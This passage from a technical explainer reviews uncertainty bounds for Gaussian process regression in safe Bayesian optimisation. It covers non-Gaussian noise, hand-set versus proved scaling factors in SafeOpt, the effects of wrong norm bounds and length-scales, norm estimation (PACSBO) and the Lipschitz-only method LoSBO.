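For δ = 0.1, the theorem would have allowed the band to miss each function in 1,000 of its 10,000 data sets. It missed none, so the bound is conservative in this setting. Some slack is expected because the theorem covers all data set sizes simultaneously, inputs chosen by an algorithm and the least favourable function of norm 2, whereas the test used one size, random inputs and 50 functions from one generator. Fiedler and colleagues warn about the generator in particular, because a second method of drawing functions with the same kernel and norm produced visibly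 sharper turns. When they reduced β towards 2 with δ = 0.01, bands for the squared exponential kernel failed much more often than 1% of the time, especially on the functions with sharper turns. For the Matérn kernel, even β = 2 produced no failures.

They also used the bound in a model predictive controller for a simulated mass on a spring with unknown friction. Without learning, the controller had to allow for a friction term anywhere between −7 and 7. A band learned from 100 measurements, with δ = 0.001, let it plan much less conservatively. Part of that gain comes from the norm assumption alone, because the kernel had k(x, x) = 4 and the norm was 2, so the trivial bound already limits the term to between −4 and 4. The missing factor could matter a lot here because the noise was small. If λ was set to the true noise variance of 0.0001, the noise part of β should have been at least 100 times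 larger than the printed formula gives.

### Noise that is not sub-Gaussian

All the formulas so far break down if the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, published bounds for several other kinds of noise in May. They keep the two sources of error apart instead of multiplying a single σ by a single β:

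|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B · √( σ²(x) − λ Σ aᵢ(x)² ) + noise term

The first term is the exact norm from the derivation above, without the rounding up to σ(x). In the worked example, it is 0.93 instead of 1.30.

For the noise term, they don't use Cauchy–Schwarz to separate x from the noise. They apply a standard inequality to the weighted sum Σ aᵢ(x) εᵢ at each point of a grid, split δ over the grid points and the rounds, and use the continuity of the kernel to cover the inputs in between. At a single input, with ‖a‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared weights and a_max for the largest weight in absolute value, the noise terms are:

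| What is known about the noise | Noise term at one input |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with scale R | √(2 ln(2/δ)) · R‖a‖ |
| Never beyond ±m, standard deviation s | the smaller of √(2 ln(2/δ)) · m‖a‖ and √(2 ln(2/δ)) · s‖a‖ + ⅔ ln(2/δ) · m·a_max |
| Sub-exponential with scales ν and α | the larger of √(2 ln(2/δ)) · ν‖a‖ and 2 ln(2/δ) · α·a_max |
| Standard deviation at most s, nothing else | s‖a‖ / √δ |

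*Sub-exponential* noise has tails that shrink like exp(−s) instead of exp(−s²). Teutsch and colleagues give the errors of wind power forecasts as an example. A bound can also be proved from the variance alone, but it is much looser. With δ = 0.01, the factor in front of s‖a‖ at one input is 10, compared with 3.3 for sub-Gaussian noise. For a band over 10,000 grid points, the variance-only factor rises to about 1,400 and the sub-Gaussian factor to 5.5, because the variance-only factor depends on the square root of the number of grid points and the sub-Gaussian factor on its logarithm.

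In the worked example, the sub-Gaussian bound at one fixed query is 0.93 + 0.74 = 1.67, which is below the trivial bound of 2. A bound that holds for all inputs and rounds would be wider.

Teutsch and colleagues compared the total size of the bands for up to 1,000 random data points in one, two and three dimensions. Their bounds were tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting. A second bound by Fiedler and colleagues, which also treats the noise separately, was up to 7.5% tighter than theirs when data were scarce, but became looser as data accumulated because its scaling factor grows with √n. In a simulated control task with a safety constraint and plenty of data, the controller found a certified action in the largest share of states when it used the new bound. The comparison with Abbasi-Yadkori is somewhat unfair because the baseline repeats the formula without the square root on the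 determinant, which inflates the noise part of its β by up to 41%.

When the noise was sub-exponential, the bound designed for such noise gave a band more than 100 times smaller than the band from an earlier method that discards very large measurements. With this bound, the controller found a certified action in 71.6% of states after 1,000 measurements, while with the variance-only bound it never found one.

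Teutsch and colleagues also cover noise that is correlated over time, such as lasting gusts of wind, if the engineer can bound the correlations. The martingale theorems exclude such gusts.

However, their proof treats the inputs as fixed in advance. If a learner chooses inputs in response to earlier noise, the weights aᵢ(x) depend on that noise, and the inequality for a sum with fixed weights no longer applies. The theorem therefore suits a controller that learns from a planned experiment. It does not, as stated, cover SafeOpt, although Teutsch and colleagues mention safe Bayesian optimisation as an application. Other researchers have extended the martingale argument. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives confidence widths under other kinds of noise for GP-UCB, whose inputs depend on past data. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025)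 proves an inequality that uses a bound on the noise variance, and this bound may change with the data collected so far.

### Drawing the function from the prior

A Bayesian proof needs no norm bound. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that f is a random draw from the GP prior and that the noise is Gaussian. At any single input, f(x) then has exactly the Gaussian distribution that the model reports. To cover all inputs, they place a grid of M points over the region and add a term c for the gaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all x,

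|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ)) · σ(x) + c

The term c depends on the grid spacing and on how fast f, μ and σ can change, and a fine enough grid makes it as small as one likes. The factor in front of σ grows slowly as the grid gets finer. On an interval of length 2 with δ = 0.01, it is 4.9 at a spacing of 0.001 and 6.2 at a spacing a thousand times finer. The Lipschitz constant of f can come from a simple physical model, or from a second theorem that derives one from the prior. An engineer can compute everything in the bound, which contains neither B nor the information gain.

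The theorem of Lederer and colleagues covers one data set, so a learner has to divide δ among its rounds. But the proof needs no martingale argument, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior however the learner used past data to choose its inputs. Srinivas and colleagues had already proved a version for a finite set D of inputs, with β = √(2 ln(|D| t² π² / (6δ))) in round t. For 1,000 inputs, δ = 0.01 and t = 100, β is 6.5.

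The Bayesian assumption also admits rougher functions. Lederer and colleagues point out that the RKHS is usually small compared with the range of functions the prior can produce. For the squared exponential kernel, the RKHS contains only extremely smooth (analytic) functions, while samples from the prior can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. If a function is drawn from the prior and evaluated at n inputs, the smallest-norm RKHS function through those values has a squared norm of n on average, so 10,000 inputs already require a norm of about 100. The norm grows without limit as n grows, and a function drawn from such a prior lies outside the RKHS with probability one. Neither theorem is therefore a special case of the other. Chowdhury and Gopalan, who assume a fixed function, state that they use the GP prior only to design their algorithm.

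Lederer and colleagues argue that their assumption is weaker and more practical, since engineers can't calculate the constants in the RKHS bounds and have to guess them. They add that the earlier bounds require bounded noise, which is true of Srinivas and colleagues' bound but not of Chowdhury and Gopalan's. Fiedler and colleagues respond by defending the frequentist reading, on the grounds that robust control needs a guarantee for the one real system, not an average over the prior.

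Fiedler and colleagues are right about the logic. A manufacturer might accept a Bayesian guarantee with δ = 1% for a fleet of 1,000 robots whose differences follow the prior, since the band would fail for about ten of them at most. For a single robot, the 1% describes the engineer's beliefs about its dynamics and is only as good as those beliefs.

But the frequentist guarantee covers the worst case only among functions whose norm is at most B. An engineer who picks B = 2 because it seems reasonable is also relying on a belief about the dynamics, and this belief is harder to check against experience than a prior. The engineer can plot sample functions from a prior and judge whether they look like plausible friction curves, but can't tell as directly from a friction curve whether its norm is 2 or 20.

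## Scaling factors set by hand

Researchers running these algorithms have mostly ignored the formulas for β and picked a constant. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, set β to 2 when they tuned the controller of a real quadrotor. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the same value in their 2017 pendulum experiment. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also used 2, for a rover that has to explore Mars without attempting slopes steeper than 30 degrees. Helwa and colleagues (2019) and Baumann and colleagues (2021) used 3, and Sukhija and colleagues (2022) used 4. Even the original SafeOpt experiments seem to have relied on a heuristic, though Sui and colleagues did not report the exact settings.

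### Why the proved values went unused

The pendulum paper explains that the proved intervals are conservative and that β = 2 lets the algorithm learn from less data. The quadrotor paper treats β as a number the engineer chooses to get the desired confidence interval. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* adds that the proved bands can prevent exploration altogether.

Suppose the norm bound is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ equals the noise variance and δ = 1%. After one measurement at the starting input, σ there is 0.10 and Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gives β = 13.7, so the band extends about 1.4 either side of the mean. SafeOpt can certify a neighbouring input only if the lower end of the band is above the safety limit, so the value at the starting input has to exceed the limit by about 1.4. With β = 2, a margin of 0.2 is enough. Even after twenty measurements at the same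 input, the band from Abbasi-Yadkori's formula would extend 0.32 either side of the mean.

The constant gives a much weaker guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee holds for each state separately, not for all states jointly, and only under a Bayesian interpretation.

The formula also cannot justify β = 2 for an especially simple function. When λ equals the variance of Gaussian noise, the noise part of β is at least √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 3.0 for δ = 1% and 2.4 for δ = 5%. Even with a norm bound of zero and no data, β = 2 corresponds to a failure probability of 13.5%.

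### Testing β = 2 on known functions

β = 2 may still work in practice, because a proved β can be much larger than necessary. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested β = 2 under favourable conditions, with a GP that had the correct kernel, length-scale and noise level. The researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 random inputs between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then checked on a fine grid whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function.

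On average, the band missed the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. If every function had the same 27% chance of a miss, the standard deviation would be about 45. If the band always missed 27 of the functions and never missed the other 73, it would be about 4,450. The result is much closer to the second case, so the misses cluster on some functions. For those, β = 2 fails almost every time, and repeating the experiment with fresh noise would hardly help. An engineer has only one function and doesn't know whether it is one of those.

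The two versions of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* give different ranges for the check. The published version uses 0 to 1 for both the inputs and the check. The March 2024 preprint uses the same range for the inputs, but −2 to 2 for the functions and the check. Both versions report the same counts, so one of the descriptions must be wrong, presumably the preprint's.

The difference affects how to interpret the misses. Far from any data, the band with β = 2 runs from −2 to 2, while a function of norm 10 can reach values up to 10. If the preprint were right, many of the misses could lie in the three quarters of the range that contain no measurements. Such misses would still violate the calibration assumption, but they would be less surprising than misses between the data points.

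### From a wrong band to an unsafe trial

A second experiment avoids this ambiguity by counting unsafe trials directly. The researchers ran SafeOpt with β = 2 and set everything else correctly, using a Lipschitz constant 10% above the true one as a precaution. They put the safety limit slightly below the function's average value, so part of the range was unsafe. Of 10,000 runs on one function, each from a random safe starting point, 2,862 broke the limit.

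The researchers chose this function because it showed many violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports violations in an average of 3.95% of runs across all 100 functions. They defend the choice in the appendix, arguing that a safety guarantee has to hold for every function it covers and that 10,000 runs are too many for the result to be a fluke. This is a sound argument against the guarantee, since a single function with a failure rate of 29% refutes a promise of 1%. For a typical machine, the 3.95% average is a better guide than the 29%, to the extent that random functions resemble the performance of real controllers.

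The failure rate for one of the functions is seven times that average. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that β = 2 works as expected, because the average is below the 5% that many people associate with two standard deviations.

The violation rate is far below the 27% of bands that failed to contain their function. The two experiments used different data, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but some gap is expected because a wrong band can cause a violation only where SafeOpt relies on it. The Lipschitz constant also limits how far the algorithm can move based on a wrong bound.

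The quadrotor experiment lacked this second protection because Berkenkamp and colleagues used the variant of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant, to avoid tuning another parameter. The tests did not include this variant, so its violation rate with β = 2 could well be higher.

### The record on real robots

The best argument for hand-set constants is that they have worked. In the quadrotor experiment, the algorithm chose among 10,000 combinations of two controller settings, some of which would certainly have crashed the vehicle. It started from a poor but stable controller and found a fast, smooth one within 30 flights, none of which fell below the safety limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an ordinary optimiser would have begun with a setting that makes the quadrotor unstable. (The quadrotor crash described earlier had a different cause, a safety constraint that measured the wrong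 thing.) *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* also accepts that a constant can be a useful heuristic and cites several successful applications.

A constant β can also be safer than it looks, because the half-width of the band is βσ and an engineer can widen it through σ. If the model's prior standard deviation and noise standard deviation both double, its mean predictions stay the same but σ doubles, so β = 2 gives the same band that β = 4 gave before. The quadrotor paper points out that engineers can usually err toward a wider band by choosing large variances and short length-scales. But no theorem gives the variance needed to make β = 2 sufficient.

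The record would be more convincing if it contained more runs per machine. On the function with 2,862 violations, a single run has a 71% chance of finishing without a violation, and five runs in a row have about a 19% chance. An engineer would need about 300 runs without a violation, all on the same system, to support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but tuning a robot usually takes one run. Success on other robots adds little evidence because the misses cluster on particular functions.

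Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt for a setting where even one unsafe trial is unacceptable, so more runs would not solve the problem there. Normally, an engineer tunes a parameter by trying a value and changing it if the result is bad. For β, the bad result is an unsafe trial, so by the time the engineer learns that β was too small, the robot has crashed or the patient has been hurt. This is why *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* argues that β has to be right from the first trial, without a tuning phase.

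A simulator could allow tuning without risk, but the safety of the real machine would then depend on how closely the simulator matches it.

This matters little for many robots. If a few failures are acceptable, β is an ordinary tuning parameter, and some other optimisation methods allow for occasional crashes. The paper concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as used in practice, behave cautiously but do not enforce a hard safety limit. That seems fair, but it is less reassuring for some of the other applications the paper lists, such as automatically adjusting deep brain stimulation.

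### SafeOpt with a computed β

The obvious remedy is to put a proved β back into the algorithm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* does this with Real-β-SafeOpt, which keeps the original SafeOpt, including its Lipschitz constant, but recalculates β from Abbasi-Yadkori's formula after every measurement. The researchers claim no new theory, since the algorithm and the formula already existed, but they knew of no earlier work that had combined and tested them. The formula needs the determinant of a matrix that grows with the data, but this takes little computation because tuning a machine rarely involves more than a few dozen trials.

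With δ = 1% and the true norm of 10, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations in 10,000 runs on the function that had caused so much trouble. It had none on the other 99 functions either:

| | SafeOpt with β = 2 | Real-β-SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average over functions | 3.95% | 0% |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 0% |
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 30.40% |
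| Final performance | 88.75% | 82.45% |

Final performance is 0% for an input exactly at the safety limit and 100% for the best input anywhere. Rigour lowered it by about six percentage points.

The larger drawback is that almost a third of the runs never started because, as in the worked example, the starting input did not clear the limit by enough. These runs were safe only because they did not explore, so they add no evidence for the band. But about 700,000 runs did explore, and none of them tried an unsafe input.

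The square root missing from the printed formula explains little of this caution. With two measurements far apart, omitting it would raise β only from 14.3 to 15.3. Most of β comes from the norm of 10, which correcting the noise term would not reduce.

The researchers say that a meaningful comparison with hand-set constants is impossible because the two approaches solve different problems. If someone finds a good constant by trial and error, any violations during the search should be counted. If someone picks a constant from experience, they have given up the hard safety requirement. The table is still useful to an engineer who has to choose between the two approaches. The engineer notices at once when Real-β-SafeOpt is too cautious and can keep the old controller, but gets no warning that a hand-set β is too small before an unsafe trial.

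The proved β was probably larger than necessary. The guarantee allowed violations in 1% of runs, or 100 of the 10,000 on each function, and none occurred. Some value between 2 and 14 would presumably have kept all 100 functions safe and let more runs start. But the researchers could look for such a value only because they knew the functions and could simulate a million runs.

Real-β-SafeOpt does not require a guess for β, but it still requires the right kernel, the noise scale, a valid norm bound, a Lipschitz constant and a safe starting point. In the experiments, the researchers knew all of this because they had generated the functions themselves. They gave the algorithm the exact norm and calculated the Lipschitz constant from the function it was supposed to explore. With a real machine, an engineer has to guess the norm bound instead of β.

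## When the norm bound or the kernel is wrong

If an engineer chooses a norm bound B that is too low, or a kernel that doesn't fit the function, the confidence band can miss the function even though the formula for β is correct.

### Why B is hard to know

The RKHS norm has no direct physical meaning, unlike quantities an engineer may know, such as how fast a joint can turn or how much a motor can lift. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known ways of expressing the norm and finds none that turns realistic knowledge about a system into a number. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises fast variation. This helps intuition, but the penalty rises too steeply with frequency for anyone to estimate the norm this way. Under the squared exponential kernel, a ripple with a wavelength of one length-scale adds more than 10,000 times as much to the norm as a slow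 variation of the same size. A ripple a thousandth the size of the main trend can therefore raise the norm more than tenfold, even though it would usually be hidden by measurement noise.

Measurements can't show that B is large enough, because they bound the norm of f only from below. In an earlier example, a function that equals 1 at one input and 2.5 at another needed a norm of at least 3.0. Exact measurements of 1 and 2.5 at those inputs would therefore rule out B = 2, but they would not rule out a norm of 1,000. If a nonzero function g in the RKHS is zero at every measured input, adding a multiple of g to f leaves the measurements unchanged but can make the norm as large as we like. An upper bound has to come from an assumption about what f does between the data points.

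SafeOpt needs a numerical bound B on the norm to compute β, whereas many other kernel methods only require the norm to be finite. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues expected that domain knowledge could supply this bound and left the details to future work. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a 2025 paper with the same first author, concluded that typical engineering knowledge can't yet provide it.

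### Guessing too low or too high

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested what a wrong guess does. The researchers ran SafeOpt with a computed β and δ = 1% on their 100 functions, all with a norm of 10, and varied only B:

| | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average over functions | 0.86% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 13.38% | 0% | 0% |
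| Runs that never started | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function broke the safety limit. If B had been valid, the theorem would have limited this to 100 runs, or 1%. The average violation rate across functions was 0.86%, which is below 1%, so the average alone doesn't reveal the problem, as with β = 2.

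There isn't much room to pick a generous B as a precaution. In the previous section's example with a single measurement, the starting input had to clear the safety limit by about 1.4 with B = 10, and it has to clear it by 2.4 with B = 20. In the test, doubling B stopped more than two thirds of the runs before they began. The researchers add that nobody can say what a very conservative guess would be. For a given controller, B = 100 might be far too cautious or still too low.

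### Kernels with the wrong length-scale

The norm is defined relative to a kernel, so a value of B means nothing until the kernel is fixed. The kernel's length-scale matters most in practice. With one measurement and λ = 0.01, the model's standard deviation at an input 0.2 away is 0.80 if the length-scale is 0.2 and 0.40 if it is 0.5. An engineer who assumes 0.5 when the true length-scale is 0.2 therefore underestimates the standard deviation there by half.

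Assuming too short a length-scale is the safer mistake. For the squared exponential kernel, Fiedler and colleagues state that their theorem then holds without change. It needs one qualification, because B must bound the norm under the kernel that the model actually uses. With d inputs, shortening the length-scale can raise the norm by a factor of up to

(true length-scale / assumed length-scale)^(d/2)

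For example, a single kernel bump with length-scale 0.5 has a norm of 1 under its own kernel and 1.36 under a kernel with length-scale 0.2. With one input, switching between these kernels increases a function's norm by a factor of at most 1.6. A quadrotor model with twelve state coordinates and four motor commands has 16 inputs, so the norm could grow by a factor of up to about 1,500. A short length-scale therefore keeps the band valid only if B is at least as large as the increased norm.

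A length-scale that is too long is worse, because the function's norm can become infinite. A bump with length-scale 0.2 has an infinite norm under any squared exponential kernel whose length-scale is above about 0.28, so no value of B makes the theorem apply to it. The problem is less severe with rougher kernels. For a Matérn-3/2 kernel with one input, a length-scale four times too long raises the norm at most eightfold, so a larger B could make the band valid.

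Fiedler and colleagues tested both mistakes with the set-up described earlier: 50 functions of norm 2, with 10,000 data sets for each. When the true length-scale was 0.5 and the model assumed 0.2, the band contained the function every time. They then swapped the two values, so that the model's length-scale was too long:

| δ | Average β | Misses allowed in 10,000 data sets | Functions with more misses than allowed |
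|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 1,000 | 2 of 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 100 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 10 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 1 | 13 of 50 |

More functions fail as δ gets smaller because the allowance shrinks a thousandfold while β grows by only a fifth. The test used λ = 0.5 and the formula as printed, which is missing a factor. The correct β would have been at least 4.7 to 5.7, giving wider bands that would presumably have failed less often. But the same formula produced no misses when the length-scale was right or too short, so the long length-scale clearly contributed to the failures.

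The failures depended on how Fiedler and colleagues generated the test functions. The counts in the table come from functions built from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, which tend to have sharper turns. The band never failed on functions made by the more common method, which adds up kernel bumps at random places. Those functions also all have an infinite norm under the longer kernel, so the theorem did not cover them either. If the researchers had used only the common method, they would have found no sign that a long length-scale is dangerous.

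A length-scale that is too long can also lead to unsafe trials. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* ran Real-β-SafeOpt with a Matérn kernel whose length-scale was four times the true value, and with B set to the norm under the true kernel. On the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. Shortening the length-scale to a fifth of the true value hurt performance more than lengthening it had. Replacing the Matérn kernel with a squared exponential kernel of the same length-scale barely changed performance. The researchers suspect that the length-scale matters more here than the type of kernel.

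In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring f to lie in the kernel's RKHS is not very restrictive, because many kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This is true, but the approximating function may have a very large norm, which B would have to bound, so the difficulty moves from choosing the kernel to choosing B.

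### A band that allows for the wrong kernel

Fiedler and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for when the assumed kernel is wrong. It requires a bound ε̃ on the difference between the assumed and true kernels over all pairs of inputs, and a bound B on the norm under the true kernel. For length-scales of 0.2 and 0.5, ε̃ is about 0.59, because at a distance of 0.42 the kernels equal 0.11 and 0.70. The theorem increases both β and σ and adds a term that depends on the size of the measurements.

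When Fiedler and colleagues repeated the failed test with this robust band, it contained every function in every data set, but its average width was between 95 and 97. Without any data, the norm bound of 2 already confines the function to values between −2 and 2, a band of width 4. The robust band is more than 20 times as wide, so a controller would learn nothing from it. The paper's description of this result as showing "some conservatism" understates the problem.

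More data would not help, because the added term grows at least in proportion to the number of measurements. The term doesn't vanish even when the two kernels are identical, because the proof bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their sizes. A standard matrix identity would give a term that shrinks to zero with ε̃, but it would be no improvement for a mismatch as large as the one in the test.

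The robust band therefore requires a bound on how far the assumed kernel is from the true one, instead of the true kernel itself, and it still requires B. This is little help in practice, because an engineer who doesn't know the true kernel has no obvious way to bound the distance to it, as *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* also points out.

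### Inferring the length-scale from data

Practitioners usually choose the length-scale that makes the observed data most likely. With few measurements, short and long length-scales may explain the data about equally well, and the most likely value can then be much too long. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* keeps a whole range of length-scales instead:

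1. The engineer chooses a prior distribution over length-scales, and Bayes' rule updates it with the data.
2. The method picks a shortest and a longest length-scale so that the range between them has, say, 99% of the updated probability.
3. It computes σ with the shortest length-scale and multiplies it by a factor large enough to cover every length-scale in the range.

For a function of one input, the factor is

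√(longest / shortest) · ( β_max + 2‖y‖/σ_noise )

where β_max is the largest scaling factor that any length-scale in the range requires, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements. The second term in the brackets allows for the fact that different length-scales also give different mean predictions.

As stated, this band is very wide. If the range is 0.2 to 0.5, β_max is 5, and there are 50 measurements of about 1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is about 230. Repeated measurements at one input don't narrow the band there, because ‖y‖ grows as fast as σ shrinks. It always extends about three times the function's value either side of the mean. Any practical use depends on checking how much the mean predictions really differ across the range. The paper notes that an engineer may then replace the second term with a smaller one.

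The method needs no norm bound, but it assumes that f is drawn from a GP whose length-scale is drawn from the engineer's prior. This prior is easier to judge than the bound B, but the resulting probability is Bayesian, so, as discussed earlier, it may not hold for a particular robot.

### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm bound B during exploration. It generates random functions that match the measurements up to noise, vary randomly elsewhere, and have norms known by construction. A neural network predicts a value for B, and the algorithm accepts it only if it exceeds the average norm of the random functions plus a statistical margin.

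The guarantee requires the true norm to be no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. In an example where the true norm was 1, the smallest acceptable B fell from 5.7 with 5 measurements to 3.0 with 20 and 1.7 with 50.

The upper bound on the norm comes from the design of the random functions, not from the data. In this example, the functions were sums of 100 kernel bumps with coefficients between −1 and 1. If the true function is far more complex than the functions this design tends to produce, the average is too low. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that such functions exist, and that the danger is greatest when the true norm is large, measurements are few and the coefficients are tightly limited. They prove only that B is large enough with high probability, and leave a proof of safety to future work.

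The 2025 paper gives that proof under a different condition. In every round, given the data so far, the norm of f and the norms of the random functions must be independent draws from the same probability distribution. The algorithm can then treat the true norm as one more draw. In the experiments, it generates 1,000 random functions, discards those with the highest norms (just under 80), and uses the highest remaining norm as B. If the condition holds, B is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee has a confidence of 99% rather than 100%, because the 1,000 random functions might be an unrepresentative sample.

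The probability guaranteed by the safety theorem is the probability that B is valid times the probability that the band holds for a valid B. With the settings in the experiments, this is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. The theorem permits a failure probability of about 11%, compared with 1% when the engineer knows a valid B. Stricter settings lead to a larger B and slower exploration.

Tokmak and colleagues state that the 90% and the 99% hold for all rounds jointly. This is surprising, because the algorithm generates new random functions in each round and keeps the lowest B so far, which means one unlucky sample affects all later rounds. If each of 30 independent samples has a 1% chance of being unlucky, the chance that at least one is unlucky is 26%. One would expect to have to split the 1% over the rounds, as with the failure probability δ. The practical effect may be small, since an unlucky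 sample will usually make B only slightly too low.

A more basic problem is that the norm of a particular robot's reward function is a fixed number, not a draw from the algorithm's distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their condition puts a prior on f and that they are essentially in the Bayesian setting. They argue that guessing B in advance also restricts f, and that their restriction at least adapts to the data.

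The experiments support using the method instead of guessing B. The estimate of B was too low for 2 of 200 test functions, where the theorem would have allowed about 20. The test functions were again sums of randomly placed kernel bumps, much like the algorithm's own random functions, so the condition nearly held. The same kind of test function had hidden the effect of a long length-scale. In six simulated control tasks, the method ran no unsafe trials and improved the reward every time. SafeOpt with a low guess for B often broke the safety limit, for example by crashing a lunar lander, and with a high guess it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The method also tuned two settings of a controller for a real pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

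Part of the improvement comes from the local norms that both papers use, rather than from estimating B. A local norm describes the function only in a small region around the measurements. A function may be smooth where the controller is safe and change abruptly where the system becomes unstable. A global norm has to account for the abrupt changes even if the algorithm never reaches that region.

Instead of guessing B, an engineer using norm estimation chooses how many bumps the random functions have, how large their coefficients may be and which kernel to use. The engineer can at least plot these functions, as with samples from a GP prior. But the choices play the same role as B, and a kernel with the wrong length-scale would make this method's estimate unreliable too.

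### Safety without the band

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes a more radical change with Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). The GP still decides which input looks most useful, but it no longer decides which inputs are safe. For that, LoSBO uses a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the noise. After measuring y at an input x, it certifies every input x' with

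y − E − L · |x − x'| ≥ h

where h is the safety limit. The proof takes one line:

f(x') ≥ f(x) − L · |x − x'| ≥ y − E − L · |x − x'| ≥ h

The first inequality follows from Lipschitz continuity, the second from the noise being at most E, and the third from the rule. If h = 1, L = 2, E = 0.1 and y = 1.5, the true value is at least 1.4, so every input within 0.2 of the measured input is safe. The argument uses no kernel, norm or β, and it holds with certainty instead of high probability. A wrong GP can make LoSBO slow but not unsafe, so an engineer can set β by hand and adjust it during the run.

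On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations. Only 0.018% of its runs never started, compared with 30.40% for Real-β-SafeOpt, and its final performance was 90.90% instead of 82.45%. LoSBO probably did better because it explored with β = 2, which is too small for a valid band but harmless here. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers again calculated L from the true function and chose starting points that cleared the safety limit by at least E, which is roughly what LoSBO needs to start.

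LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a near-optimal input, because the proof of that guarantee relied on the GP's band also determining the safe set. The researchers suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some functions, although they did not come across any.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO works on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. Its safe set consists of balls around the measured inputs, each with radius (y − E − h)/L, or 0.2 in the example. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by using standard optimisation software to search each ball for the input with the highest upper bound μ + βσ. It keeps the safety guarantee because it only picks inputs inside the balls. With one parameter, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The tests also included benchmark functions with up to ten parameters.

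### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know?

The original SafeOpt already required L, so LoSBO's only new requirement is a hard limit on the noise, where sub-Gaussian noise was enough before. Gaussian noise has no such limit, but E can be set to four standard deviations. Only noise that makes an input look better than it is can cause a false certificate, and the chance that such noise exceeds E at least once in 20 trials is about 0.06%. The researchers set E to twice the noise limit because a safe input close to the safety threshold can produce a measurement below it, which might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

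LoSBO's safety guarantee can fail if the assumed L is too small. If L is 4 instead of the assumed 2, the function in the example could fall to 0.6 at an input that LoSBO has certified as safe. Tokmak and colleagues object that L, like the norm, is usually unknown and is about as difficult to estimate. They are right about estimating it from data, because two measurements can give a lower bound on L, but no finite number of measurements can give an upper bound, even if they are exact. The measurements would also have to be taken at safe inputs.

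Their paper also gives an example of how large L can be in controller tuning. In a system that starts at 1 and multiplies its state by a at each step, the state after 10,000 steps is 0.37 if a = 0.9999 and 2.72 if a = 1.0001. If the reward depends on the final distance from zero, a change of 0.0002 in the parameter changes that distance by 2.35, so L must be at least about 12,000. With a constant that large, LoSBO would hardly move.

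Engineers have other sources for L that they lack for B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* mentions physical knowledge and detailed simulations, and leaves it to practitioners to judge each case. A vehicle engineer can check and defend a Lipschitz bound such as "one more degree of steering changes the lateral force by at most this much", but there is no comparable statement for the RKHS norm. LoSBO therefore replaces B with a quantity that an engineer is more likely to know, except near the edge of stability, where L can be as hard to bound as B.

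Control engineers have long used the same two assumptions to build a complete band for a learned dynamics model. At every input x, f(x) must lie within E + L · |x − xᵢ| of each measurement yᵢ. This band satisfies the set version of calibration used by Yang and colleagues, and it needs neither a kernel nor a δ.

The drawback is that this band can require a lot of data. With L = 1 and no noise, keeping it within 0.05 of a flat function requires a measurement within 0.05 of every input. If each of a quadrotor model's 16 inputs ranges from 0 to 1, that takes more than 10²¹ measurements. A GP with a suitable kernel and a valid B can need far fewer, because it also uses the function's smoothness between measurements. Giving up B is therefore practical for tuning a few controller settings, but much less so for learning the dynamics of a whole robot.

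## Neural network models, recalibration and what tests can show

Many researchers model the dynamics of a whole robot with neural networks instead of GPs, because networks can handle more inputs and larger data sets. The proven formulas for β don't apply to these networks, so anyone who relies on a network's error bounds needs another reason to believe that the bounds contain the true function.

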